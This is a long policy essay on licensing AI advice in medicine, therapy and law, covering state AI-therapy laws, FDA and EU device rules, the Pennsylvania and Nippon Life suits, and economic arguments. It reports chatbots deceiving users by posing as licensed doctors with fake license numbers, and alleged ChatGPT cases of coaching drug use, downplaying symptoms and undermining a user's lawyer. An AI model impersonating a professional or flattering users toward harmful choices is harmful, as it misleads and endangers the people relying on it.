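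Eleven organizations made this argument to the Federation of State Medical Boards in Public Citizen's *State Medical Boards Should Oppose AI-Enabled Prescription Renewal Systems*, a 2026 letter that the National Association of Social Workers also signed. "No software application holds a medical license," they wrote. "No AI system assumes professional ethical duties." They were objecting to Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, which the state continued after its own medical licensing board called for a suspension. Even a renewal that looks routine requires someone to notice an overdue lab test or a clash with a new drug. Clinicians remain liable, but the signatories say some AI companies' contracts shield the companies from liability. They add that injured patients may struggle to get the records they need.

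The American Medical Association takes a milder position. It calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that the technology should assist physicians. Its policy is that a physician should step in at defined points in a decision, and earlier when the possible harm is greater.

State officials have made a similar argument about therapy. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the Illinois department that licenses therapists, said people deserve care from "real, qualified professionals and not computer programs". *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice, California Lawmakers Try to Set Some* (Ibarra, 2026) describes a bill by California state senator Steve Padilla that would let AI do administrative work and support clinicians but not practice psychotherapy. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

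The argument about duties is stronger against software than against the company behind it. A company can buy insurance, pay damages and lose its permission to operate, and a legislature can give it duties. Utah, for example, permits mental-health chatbots but bars their suppliers from selling what users type, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a comparison of statutes published by the maker of a mental-health app. Supporters of reserving advice to licensed humans can reply that a large company may treat a fine as a business cost, whereas a licensing board can end a therapist's career.

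### The Illinois act

Illinois put this view into law on August 1, 2025, with the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*. The act bars any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in the state, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed individual conducts it. The act defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioral health.

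Licensed therapists may still use AI for two kinds of support. Administrative support covers scheduling, billing and messages that contain no therapeutic advice. Supplementary support covers keeping records and therapy notes, finding referrals, and analyzing anonymized data on clients' progress, subject to the therapist's review. If the therapist records or transcribes a session for supplementary support, the client must first be told in writing that AI will be used and why, and must agree. Clicking "accept" on general terms of use does not count as agreement. The therapist stays responsible for everything the AI produces.

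A therapist may not let AI do any of the following:

- make therapeutic decisions independently
- communicate therapeutically with clients, which includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress
- produce recommendations or treatment plans that the therapist has not reviewed and approved
- detect emotions or mental states

AI may therefore draft a treatment plan if the therapist approves it. The ban on detecting emotions has no such exception. A program that flagged signs of despair in a session transcript would seem to break the law even if the therapist checked every flag. A therapist also could not give a client a chatbot to practice with between sessions, at least if it responded to the client's distress.

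The act's definition of "licensed professional" covers psychologists, social workers, counselors and several other groups but not physicians. Read literally, the act would therefore stop psychiatrists from offering therapy, with or without AI. Legislators probably meant to leave psychiatrists under the separate law on medical practice.

The act has three exemptions. Religious counseling must come from clergy or other religious leaders and be explicitly faith-based. Peer support must come from "individuals with lived experience" of mental illness or addiction. Both definitions describe human beings, so a chatbot that plays a priest or a recovering alcoholic would not qualify. The third exemption covers public self-help and educational material that does not claim to be therapy. A library of breathing exercises clearly fits, but it is less clear whether a chatbot that replies to a user's account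 of a panic attack does.

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the act. It may investigate any "actual, alleged, or suspected" violation, so a complaint from a member of the public is enough to start a case. After a hearing, it can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. It doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt. The act does not define how to count violations, so the fine for a chatbot with a million users could be trivial or enormous, depending on whether each product, user or conversation counts as one.

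Complaints are a weak way to find violations of the act. A user who likes a chatbot has little reason to report it, and a user it has misled may not know. The act does not require the department to test chatbots, require companies to report on them, or let injured users sue.

### The other six states

The laws of the other six states on Ruder's list of AI therapy bans differ more than that label suggests.

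Rhode Island followed the Illinois model almost word for word in June 2026. Under its law, only a licensed professional may conduct therapy, and therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or set treatment plans. Vermont passed its own version the same month.

Nevada's law, in force since July 2025, mainly regulates AI suppliers. They may not state or imply that a system is a therapist, counselor, psychiatrist or doctor, or offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Clinicians may not use AI in direct care, and schools may not use it in place of a counselor, psychologist or social worker. The maximum fine is $15,000 per violation. The law also requires a state agency to publish guidance on finding care, getting free help in a crisis and using AI safely.

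Tennessee restricts only advertising and similar claims. Since July 2026, nobody may claim that an AI system is, or can do the work of, a "qualified mental health professional". A chatbot can hold the same conversation as before if its maker drops the claim. But Tennessee, unlike Illinois and Nevada, lets users sue under its consumer protection law. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty.

Colorado and Maine also passed laws in 2026, according to The Professions Cloud's *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (2026), a guide for therapists. Moen, who lists only statutes available from official sources, includes neither state's law. Moen classifies four states as prohibiting AI therapy without a licensed professional: Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island and Vermont.

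### Rules about professional titles

A milder approach extends title protection to AI, which may then give advice but not pose as a professional.

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, is the main example. Existing state laws reserve certain terms, letters and phrases for licensed health professionals. AB 489 applies those laws to companies that develop or deploy AI, covering both their advertising and the AI's output. It also forbids wording that implies a licensed human is providing the care or advice. A chatbot may tell a user that a rash looks like eczema, but it may not sign the message "Dr. Lee". The state's health licensing boards can enforce the law, and each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation.

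Many states now have a narrower version of this rule. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares laws on chatbots that simulate a friend or partner and finds that they commonly restrict misrepresenting licensed professional services. Nine of the twelve laws take effect only in 2027.

There is good evidence that some chatbots break such rules. *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as* (White, 2026) describes the news organization Spotlight PA's test of ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. A reporter chose an existing doctor character or described one, listed symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five services (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave a false Pennsylvania medical license number when asked for one. Under the same conditions, ChatGPT, Claude and Google's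 Gemini did not claim to be licensed.

In some of these conversations, the reporter had set up the deception. A Replika character at first declined to give advice and suggested seeing a health care provider. It gave a license number only after the reporter told the character that it was a doctor. Other users would not need to do this, because some services offer ready-made doctor characters. One of them, "Dr. Jenna" on Talkie, had more than 37,000 listed connections.

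### Pennsylvania against Character.AI

Pennsylvania took a similar case to court on May 1, 2026, when its medical board and Department of State sued Character Technologies, the company behind the role-playing service Character.AI. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator searched the service for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

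The investigator wrote that they felt sad, tired and unmotivated. The character mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When asked whether it could assess the need for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It then claimed to have a degree from Imperial College London and a Pennsylvania license, and gave an invalid license number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April.

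Pennsylvania's case relies on its long-standing Medical Practice Act, which lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof that anyone was injured. The case could matter in other states, since every state has a law against practicing medicine without a license. Pennsylvania is also seeking a preliminary injunction and has opened a website where residents can report chatbots.

Character.AI displays notices that its characters are fictional. A lawyer quoted by TechTarget expects the company to invoke Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what users post. Users created many of the characters, but the company's model writes the replies. There appears to have been no ruling as of early December 2026. Even if the state wins, the judgment may rest on the false claim to a license and leave open whether an AI that makes no such claim is practicing medicine.

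### Nippon Life against OpenAI

In March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago, accusing it of practicing law without a license, interfering with a contract and abusing the legal process (Nippon Life, 2026).

Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against Nippon Life in January 2024 and gave up the right to sue over it again. A year later, she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer told her she couldn't. According to the insurer, she showed the lawyer's correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT agreed. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) recounts that she dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to prepare her own filings, including 21 motions and a subpoena. Nippon Life wants OpenAI to cover the cost of responding.

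In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill to use, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). It also argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, and that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice.

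Supporters of reserving legal advice to humans argue that software must not give it because software cannot be a lawyer. OpenAI argues from the same premise that software cannot break the law on legal practice.

Nippon Life replies that it is suing OpenAI, and that OpenAI is responsible for its tool. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) suggests that the insurer may have chosen the wrong statute. It sued under the Attorney Act, a law from the mid-1800s that says no "person" may practice law without a license. A 1917 Illinois law that bans corporations from providing legal services would fit OpenAI better, but Nippon Life did not plead it. The court could therefore reject the claim without deciding whether a company may offer legal advice through a chatbot.

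The plaintiff is also unusual in being the opponent of the person who received the advice. Laws against unlicensed practice mainly protect the recipient, and an Illinois court in 1841 described the danger as the "mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". The case was pending when Kalish wrote in October and appears to have still been undecided in early December.

### The suits over medical advice

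Families and users have brought at least four cases in California in 2026 accusing OpenAI of giving medical or mental-health advice without a license.

The parents of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI in May. They allege that ChatGPT first refused to discuss drug use, but that a later model coached their son through it and recommended a dangerous combination on the day he died. One claim is under California's rule against AI that appears to give advice from a license holder. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that the version involved is no longer available and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care (*OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026).

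Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued in July. According to *AI in Health Care*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, he alleges that ChatGPT told him his dizziness and unstable blood pressure were caused by dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control automatic body functions. He also alleges that it drew up a recovery plan and repeatedly played down his symptoms, and that in July 2025 he nearly died from a blood clot in the lungs, which doctors attributed to long immobility while following the plan. MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* includes a statement that ChatGPT "acted like a medical authority while having none of the responsibility".

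Winters wants damages and a court order that would make ChatGPT refuse to diagnose or treat anyone. Such an order would do for medicine roughly what the Illinois act tries to do for therapy. The court has grouped the suit with others in a proceeding called "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases".

In September, CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reported another suit, over advice on treating mental health problems. In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the drug that controlled her seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

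As of early December 2026, the allegations in these suits remain unproven, and no court appears to have ruled on the unlicensed-practice claims. Courts may never need to decide whether ChatGPT practiced medicine, because the Nelson and Winters suits also allege defective design and failure to warn, and the plaintiffs could win on those grounds alone.

### Assistants that never claim to be therapists

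Many people discuss their mental health with general-purpose assistants, which don't present themselves as therapists. The state bans probably don't cover these conversations.

Tennessee's law does not cover a general assistant unless the company makes the claim it forbids. Nevada's probably does not either, because nobody "specifically programmed" a general assistant to provide mental health care. A company could face more legal risk if it trained its assistant to respond well to users in crisis, since that might look like specific programming.

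The Illinois act is harder to interpret. An assistant that comforts a distressed user arguably provides a service to "improve" that person's mental health. But the wording may cover only services intended to do so, and OpenAI can answer that it offers a general tool. A broad reading would also cover meditation apps, unless they count as self-help material. The department could settle the question by fining the maker of a general-purpose assistant and defending the fine in court. It would then face a First Amendment challenge, which is more serious since the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* on what counselors may say in therapy.

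Companies also lobby over definitions. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies are trying to write chatbot safety rules that exempt some of their main products.

If general assistants are exempt, the bans mainly affect apps built for therapy. Some of these apps have clinical advisers and emergency procedures, and a user who loses one may turn to a general assistant instead. Legislators could avoid this by regulating conversations instead of products' intended purposes. Eran Kahana, a lawyer whom Pierga quotes, proposes a test of this kind for legal advice, based on what a system "is built to do and what it is built to refuse". Under such a test, an assistant could explain how settlements work but could not assess Dela Torre's.

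OpenAI moved partway toward this in October 2025, when it changed its terms to bar users from using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice, according to Nippon Life's complaint. OpenAI said at the time that the model's behavior had not changed. Kahana's test would put the burden on the company rather than on users, as the terms do.

### People who cannot get a human

A ban on AI advice does not increase the number of therapists or lawyers. More than 120 million Americans live in areas the federal government classes as short of mental health professionals. People without a lawyer filed half of new cases in federal appeals courts in 2025, according to Pierga. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people who represent themselves.

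Jonah Perlin, a Georgetown law professor whom Pierga interviewed, warns that AI can produce arguments that look convincing but are wrong, and a person without legal training may not notice. Courts have fined some litigants without legal training for citing cases that don't exist, with a $10,000 penalty in Missouri. Perlin still thinks that AI, on balance, opens the legal system to people who would otherwise have no effective access to it.

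Public Citizen and the other signatories acknowledge the shortage of medical professionals but write that it "cannot justify weakening foundational safeguards". This argument is persuasive if bad advice is worse than none. The lawsuits give examples of such harmful advice, but they are weak evidence about people who have no one else to ask. Dela Torre had a lawyer, whose advice was apparently correct, and ChatGPT led her to reject it. Nelson asked for help that no responsible doctor would have given.

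A randomized study by the Oxford Internet Institute, which ArentFox Schiff summarizes, gave more than 1,200 people medical scenarios to work through. Those who used a chatbot chose the right course of action less than half the time, no better than those who used an ordinary search. The study used models from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. If the result still held, a ban on AI medical advice would take little from patients, but it would not protect them much either, because they would search the web instead and make about as many mistakes.

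Chatbots offered through the courts are one middle course. The Alaska court system has worked with a company on a chatbot for people without lawyers, and a federal court district in New York offers one that guides users through its procedures. Both give the public free help from a source that the courts can correct. They are better suited to explaining procedure than to telling someone whether to sue.

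### Whether human review makes decisions better

Supporters of reserving advice to humans usually accept AI if a licensed person reviews its work. They assume that this review improves decisions. In August 2026, *JAMA*, which the American Medical Association (AMA) owns, published an argument that review can make decisions worse. The AMA still defends physician oversight.

Experiments support the critics. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4, then a leading model, as well as their usual resources. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 working alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Pairing the model with a physician therefore seems to have lost most of its advantage.

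In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, humans and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the human was better alone and to worsen them when the AI was. The second case will become more common as models improve.

Reviewers also miss errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

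None of these studies tested the rule the AMA and the state laws defend, which is that a professional who knows the patient must approve a decision before it takes effect. The physicians in the GPT-4 trial worked from complete written cases. In a clinic, the doctor may see that the patient is confused, or know that the patient stopped taking a drug last month, and the AI may have neither fact. Review should help most where the professional has information the AI lacks.

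Public Citizen and its allies accept much of the evidence about weak review. They warn that busy clinicians may become a "rubber-stamp" for AI and that relying on it can erode their skills. They would make review more demanding. Boards would require records of when clinicians intervene, override or reject the AI's output, and would not assume that review happens just because a physician's name is attached to the system.

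A reviewer also gives the patient someone to hold responsible, even if the review doesn't improve accuracy. But a clinician who must approve hundreds of outputs a day would take the blame for errors that nobody could reliably catch at that speed. And if the AI is usually right, a conscientious clinician who often overrides it may harm more patients than one who approves everything. With the records that Public Citizen wants, boards could compare the overrides with what later happened to the patients and see whether the overrides helped or harmed them.

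## The case for approving AI as a product, once for the whole market

The FDA reviews a drug once for the whole country, so the company that makes it doesn't apply to each state. Pharmacies across the country sell the same pill, and the company may have to pay if a defect in it injures someone. Some people want governments to treat AI advice the same way. A company sells the same model to users in Ohio and Tennessee, so a second examination in Tennessee would find little new. On this view, the company should meet one safety standard for the whole market and pay for defects.

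Doctors have their own reason to favor approving AI as a product. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that groups of health care providers were lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for these devices' safety and performance. The groups argue that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it. Hospitals usually can't correct a model themselves, even when they have to pay for its errors.

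### Intended use, risk class and clearance

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease, unless a specific exclusion applies. According to the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for the agency's advisers, evidence of that intent can include the product's design and how the company distributes it, as well as the maker's own statements.

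Suppose a company builds a chatbot for people who sleep badly. If the company sells it as a way to wind down before bed, it is probably a wellness product that needs no clearance. If the company claims that it treats insomnia, the same software is a device. The FDA puts devices in three classes by risk, and most in the lowest class need no review before sale. The others reach the market by one of three routes:

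- Premarket notification, known as 510(k), is for low- to moderate-risk devices. The company shows that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already legally on sale.
- A De Novo request is for a low- to moderate-risk device that has no such predecessor.
- Premarket approval is for high-risk devices. The company must prove safety and effectiveness independently.

The FDA has authorized insomnia software before, but none that generates its own replies, so the chatbot might need a De Novo request. The company would normally run a randomized trial against a sham version of the app, because many people in behavioral studies improve on a placebo. Authorization would cover the whole country, but only for insomnia, so the company could not then start selling the chatbot as a treatment for depression.

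A significant change to a device normally requires a new application. To accommodate frequent retraining, the FDA lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains that the plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes. For generative AI, the agency would also look at the limits on automatic updates and how the company tells users about them.

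Such a plan works best when the device maker controls the changes. If the sleep chatbot runs on another company's model, that company may replace the model for reasons unrelated to sleep. The chatbot's maker must then keep using the old version, if it can, or test the new one.

The FDA had not authorized any generative AI device by September 2026, according to MedTech Dive, but a pilot program called TEMPO lets some companies collect data from real patients without prior authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

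### Decision-support and wellness software

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in January, interprets the 2016 exemption for software that helps clinicians decide. To qualify, software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as heart tracings and continuous glucose readings.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or published guidelines.
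3. It makes recommendations to a health professional without replacing the professional's judgment.
4. It explains their basis well enough for the professional to review them independently.

Small differences can decide whether a product needs review. The FDA intends to regulate a program that predicts heart problems within the next 24 hours, but not one that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking and blood pressure. The agency reasons that in urgent cases a doctor is unlikely to have time to check the basis for the software's prediction. Similarly, a phone photo of a rash counts as a medical image once software analyzes it for a medical purpose.

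Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a single recommendation usually counted as a medical device. In its 2026 guidance, the agency says it will not enforce the device rules on such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA can reverse this choice without a new law.

FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) sets a similarly lenient policy for low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the agency issued the two documents without asking for public comment, and that the commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said they would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Companies sell most mental-health apps as wellness products, which the FDA does not review.

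### Why general assistants mostly escape review

The decision-support exemption does not cover ChatGPT when it advises a patient, because under the January guidance, software that makes medical recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device. General assistants avoid review mainly because their developers sell them for almost any purpose and disclaim medical use. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, for example, it let users connect their medical records but said the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

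This protection may not last, since the FDA can infer intent from more than a disclaimer. An assistant looks much like a medical product if it reads users' lab results and its maker advertises its skill with health questions. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* interprets a recent FDA paper as a sign that substance and context will matter more than labels. But the agency does not appear to have tried this argument against a major general assistant.

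Businesses and patient groups disagree about how much AI software regulators should oversee. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asked the FDA to keep software that does not meet the legal definition of a device out of any new framework. Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that it wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. Under current rules, a company that openly offers treatment and runs a trial faces review, while a general assistant with far more users does not.

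### The European route

In the European Union, the maker of a medical device checks it against the 2017 device regulation, in a process called conformity assessment, and then applies the CE mark. No central agency clears the device. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the assessment involves a notified body, an independent organization that a national authority has approved to inspect the maker's technical files and quality controls. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment nearly always needs a notified body, and moves into a higher risk class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm.

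A product with the CE mark can be sold in every EU member state. No state may require a second approval, or even a registration like the one it requires of a doctor who moves there. National authorities can still order an unsafe product off the market. Europe's device rules also depend on the purpose the maker states, so they mostly don't apply to general assistants.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body. Its maker must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and test for accuracy and security. The notified body would check compliance with both these duties and the device rules, so the maker would not need a separate approval.

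These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the act lists individually, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed that the duties no longer apply directly to medical devices, whose own rules overlap with them.

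### One clearance for a system that answers anything

The FDA partly accepts Bressman's objection that device review does not suit general-purpose models. The agency wrote in an August 2026 discussion paper that "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for its usual testing (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

The paper suggests testing competence instead, an idea the FDA bases partly on how clinicians qualify. Lenz (2026) describes the steps in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The FDA would first rate the product's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Benchmark tests would then measure its clinical knowledge, analysis and safety behavior. Clinical confirmation would follow, for example on past patients' data or in "shadow deployment", in which the product runs alongside normal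 care without affecting it. The standard might be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). The FDA might also accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward.

This resembles the proposals to license AI as a practitioner, but the permission would still be for a product. The FDA would evaluate the finished service that users see, not the underlying model. A model's developer could give the agency confidential information in a "master file", which any company building on the model could rely on. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and each device company would still have to show that its device is safe and effective.

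Lenz, who advises device companies, doubts that the approach is new, because the two stages of testing amount to the verification and validation that device makers already do. The paper also doesn't explain how to set a passing standard for a product whose outputs vary. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered before to accept later data in place of earlier proof, but has been reluctant to do so. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that perform a doctor's duties, and FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether new legislation is necessary. The agency has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

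The FDA's reply works fairly well for a service with a defined job. Examiners cannot try everything a patient might type to the sleep chatbot, but they can sample the problems people with insomnia bring. A general assistant has no such set of problems. Its developer could submit a medical version as a separate product, but users could still ask the ordinary one the same questions.

### What an injured user must prove

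Product liability can cover general assistants more easily, because a maker is responsible for uses it should have foreseen as well as those it intended. OpenAI can foresee that people will ask ChatGPT about their symptoms.

In a product liability case, a plaintiff must show that the defendant supplied a product, that it was defective when it left the maker, and that the defect caused the injury. The defect can be in the product's manufacture, warnings or design. In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In others, the test is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

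| | Malpractice | Design defect |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant | The professional, and often the employer | The maker, and often the seller |
| Relationship | The plaintiff was usually a patient or client | None needed; a bystander can sue |
| Main question | Did this person act as a competent colleague would have? | Could the maker reasonably have made the product safer? |
| Purely financial loss | Often recoverable, especially from lawyers | Usually not recoverable |

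A finding of defective design affects everyone who uses the product, while a malpractice verdict concerns one professional's conduct in one case. The maker therefore has a strong reason to change the design. But a wrong answer does not by itself prove a defect, since even a well-designed assistant will make some mistakes. The plaintiff may have to identify a workable change, such as refusing to recommend drug combinations, and show that it would have prevented the injury. That is harder if the developer has since retired the model.

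Courts also have to decide whether the advice is a product. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide, because the ideas in a book are not a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide to proceed, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties later settled. A court could treat bad medical advice from a chatbot as either a design defect or an expressed idea.

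A new EU directive defines software as a product and covers products sold from December 9, 2026. But its preamble excludes information, so the same dispute may arise in Europe.

Approval before sale can also weaken liability afterward. In the United States, premarket approval of a high-risk medical device blocks many state-law suits over the device's design, though 510(k) clearance generally does not.

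### Nippon Life as a product case

Nippon Life sued OpenAI over court filings that ChatGPT helped a former claimant write. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that this is really a product case. To rule on the insurer's claim of unauthorized practice, the court has to decide whether an AI can practice law. With a design claim, it would only have to decide whether OpenAI should have foreseen the harm and could have prevented it with a better design.

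The article finds foreseeability easy to show, because OpenAI had advertised that its model could pass the bar exam. As safer designs, it proposes refusals to draw conclusions about a user's own legal situation, notices listing courts whose rules the system lacks information about, and outside vetting before release. It also argues that liability for each wrong answer would make every conversation a possible lawsuit, whereas a ruling on the design would set a standard for other systems. OpenAI's terms of use would be a weak defense, since a disclaimer does not free a manufacturer from liability for an unreasonably dangerous design.

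Product liability fits OpenAI's role better than the claim that it acted as a lawyer, but it has two problems. First, built-in refusals would also withhold useful answers from people who cannot afford a lawyer, and a court comparing designs would have to weigh that loss. Second, Nippon Life lost money on legal costs, and Illinois has barred most product claims for purely financial loss since a 1982 state supreme court decision. A tenant who missed a filing deadline because of a chatbot's advice could face the same obstacle. Product liability therefore suits physical injuries from medical advice, such as those alleged in the Nelson and Winters suits, better than most legal mistakes.

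### No product regulator for law or ordinary counseling

The FDA can regulate a chatbot that claims to treat depression, but it has no clear role when a chatbot helps someone through a divorce or a conflict at work. Counselors need a license to give much of this help.

No US agency tests legal software before it goes on sale. The Federal Trade Commission can act afterward against false advertising, as it did against DoNotPay. The company had called its service "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like a lawyer, and it agreed to pay $193,000. In Europe, the AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that help judges research and apply the law, but not systems that advise the public.

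The Stanford article proposes a certification system in which outside reviewers would vet legal AI, and developers who passed would get some protection from liability. Neither Congress nor the American Bar Association has created such a system. Reviewers would have to test the same product against each state's law, because rules such as the deadline for suing a landlord may differ between states. Drug regulators mostly avoid this problem, since a dose that is safe in Ohio is also safe in Tennessee.

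## The case for leaving AI advice unlicensed

Some economists who distrust licensing and some lawyers who defend free speech would leave AI advice unlicensed, for independent reasons. The economists argue that licensing makes advice scarce and expensive, and that cheaper rules can deal with bad advice. The lawyers argue that advice is speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects even where licensing would be good policy.

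### Friedman on licensing and certification

The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known case against licensing in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He argued that under certification, cautious patients can insist on a certified doctor and others can choose someone cheaper, while licensing only removes the cheaper choice. The health economist Uwe Reinhardt, in a passage that Econlib reprints, explains that certification would in practice amount to title protection, since only people with a physician's training could call themselves M.D.s.

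Defenders of licensing usually reply that patients cannot judge a doctor's competence. Friedman called this "a strictly paternalistic argument that has little or no appeal", in a passage quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist. He gave more weight to harm to third parties, such as an epidemic caused by an incompetent doctor. AI legal advice can also harm third parties. Nippon Life says it had to pay lawyers to answer motions that Graciela Dela Torre prepared with ChatGPT.

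Friedman also argued that patients who couldn't judge doctors themselves could rely on large medical firms. Without licensing, these firms would hire doctors, check their work and protect the firm's reputation, much as a department store vouches for its goods. An AI company with a billion users has a reputation to protect too. But concern for reputation leads a seller to do good work only if buyers can tell good work from bad. Most colds clear up whatever a chatbot recommends, and a tenant who drops a valid claim on bad advice may never learn that the claim was valid.

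### Boards and their competitors

The second part of the economic case concerns the people who run licensing. The Fraser Institute's *Policy Analysis* (2022) updates Friedman's examples, starting with New York's barbers, who need 53 days of training. Customers are unlikely to have asked for this requirement. *Economics of Occupational Licensing*, an early study with Illinois figures from 1958, concluded from informal evidence that officials ran licensing laws to raise practitioners' incomes. The complaints about unlicensed workers did not come from consumers.

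After dentists in North Carolina complained that beauty salons were whitening teeth at lower prices, the state's dental board sent dozens of letters ordering the salons and other competitors to stop. Most of the board's members were practicing dentists. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that federal antitrust law applies to such a board unless the state actively supervises it.

A board of therapists that ruled on AI therapy would have a stronger motive to limit competition, because a chatbot costs users little or nothing. Licensing could also protect the largest AI companies from smaller ones. OpenAI can afford exams, supervised trials and lawyers in every state capital, while many startups can't. An economist who follows Friedman would therefore have reason to oppose both licensing AI systems and letting the professions control advice.

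### People who would otherwise have no advice

Cheap legal advice might help many people who are sued over debts in New York. According to *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, debt-collection suits make up about a quarter of all cases in the state's courts. In 70% to 90% of them, the defendant never appears and the creditor wins without having to prove anything. Some of these defendants owe less than the creditor claims, or nothing.

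New York offers defendants a one-page form with boxes to check, but the boxes refer to the statute of limitations, the duty to mitigate damages and "laches", a defense based on unreasonable delay. A chatbot can explain these terms for free. Since a defendant who does nothing will usually lose, even mediocre advice could help.

The suit over the woman with epilepsy is evidence against the economic argument. If her parents' allegations are true, she would have been safer with no advice. The argument is strongest where doing nothing is harmful, and weakest where a person who acts on bad advice can't undo the damage.

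### What would replace the license

Opponents of licensing would still give people some protection against bad advice. They would combine disclosure, voluntary certification, fraud law and liability for harm.

A disclosure rule would make a company tell users that they are talking to an AI, that it holds no license, and perhaps how it performed on tests. This costs little and leaves the choice to the user, but it works only if people read the notice and act on it. Character.AI labeled its characters as fictional, but Pennsylvania's complaint describes one that claimed to be a psychiatrist.

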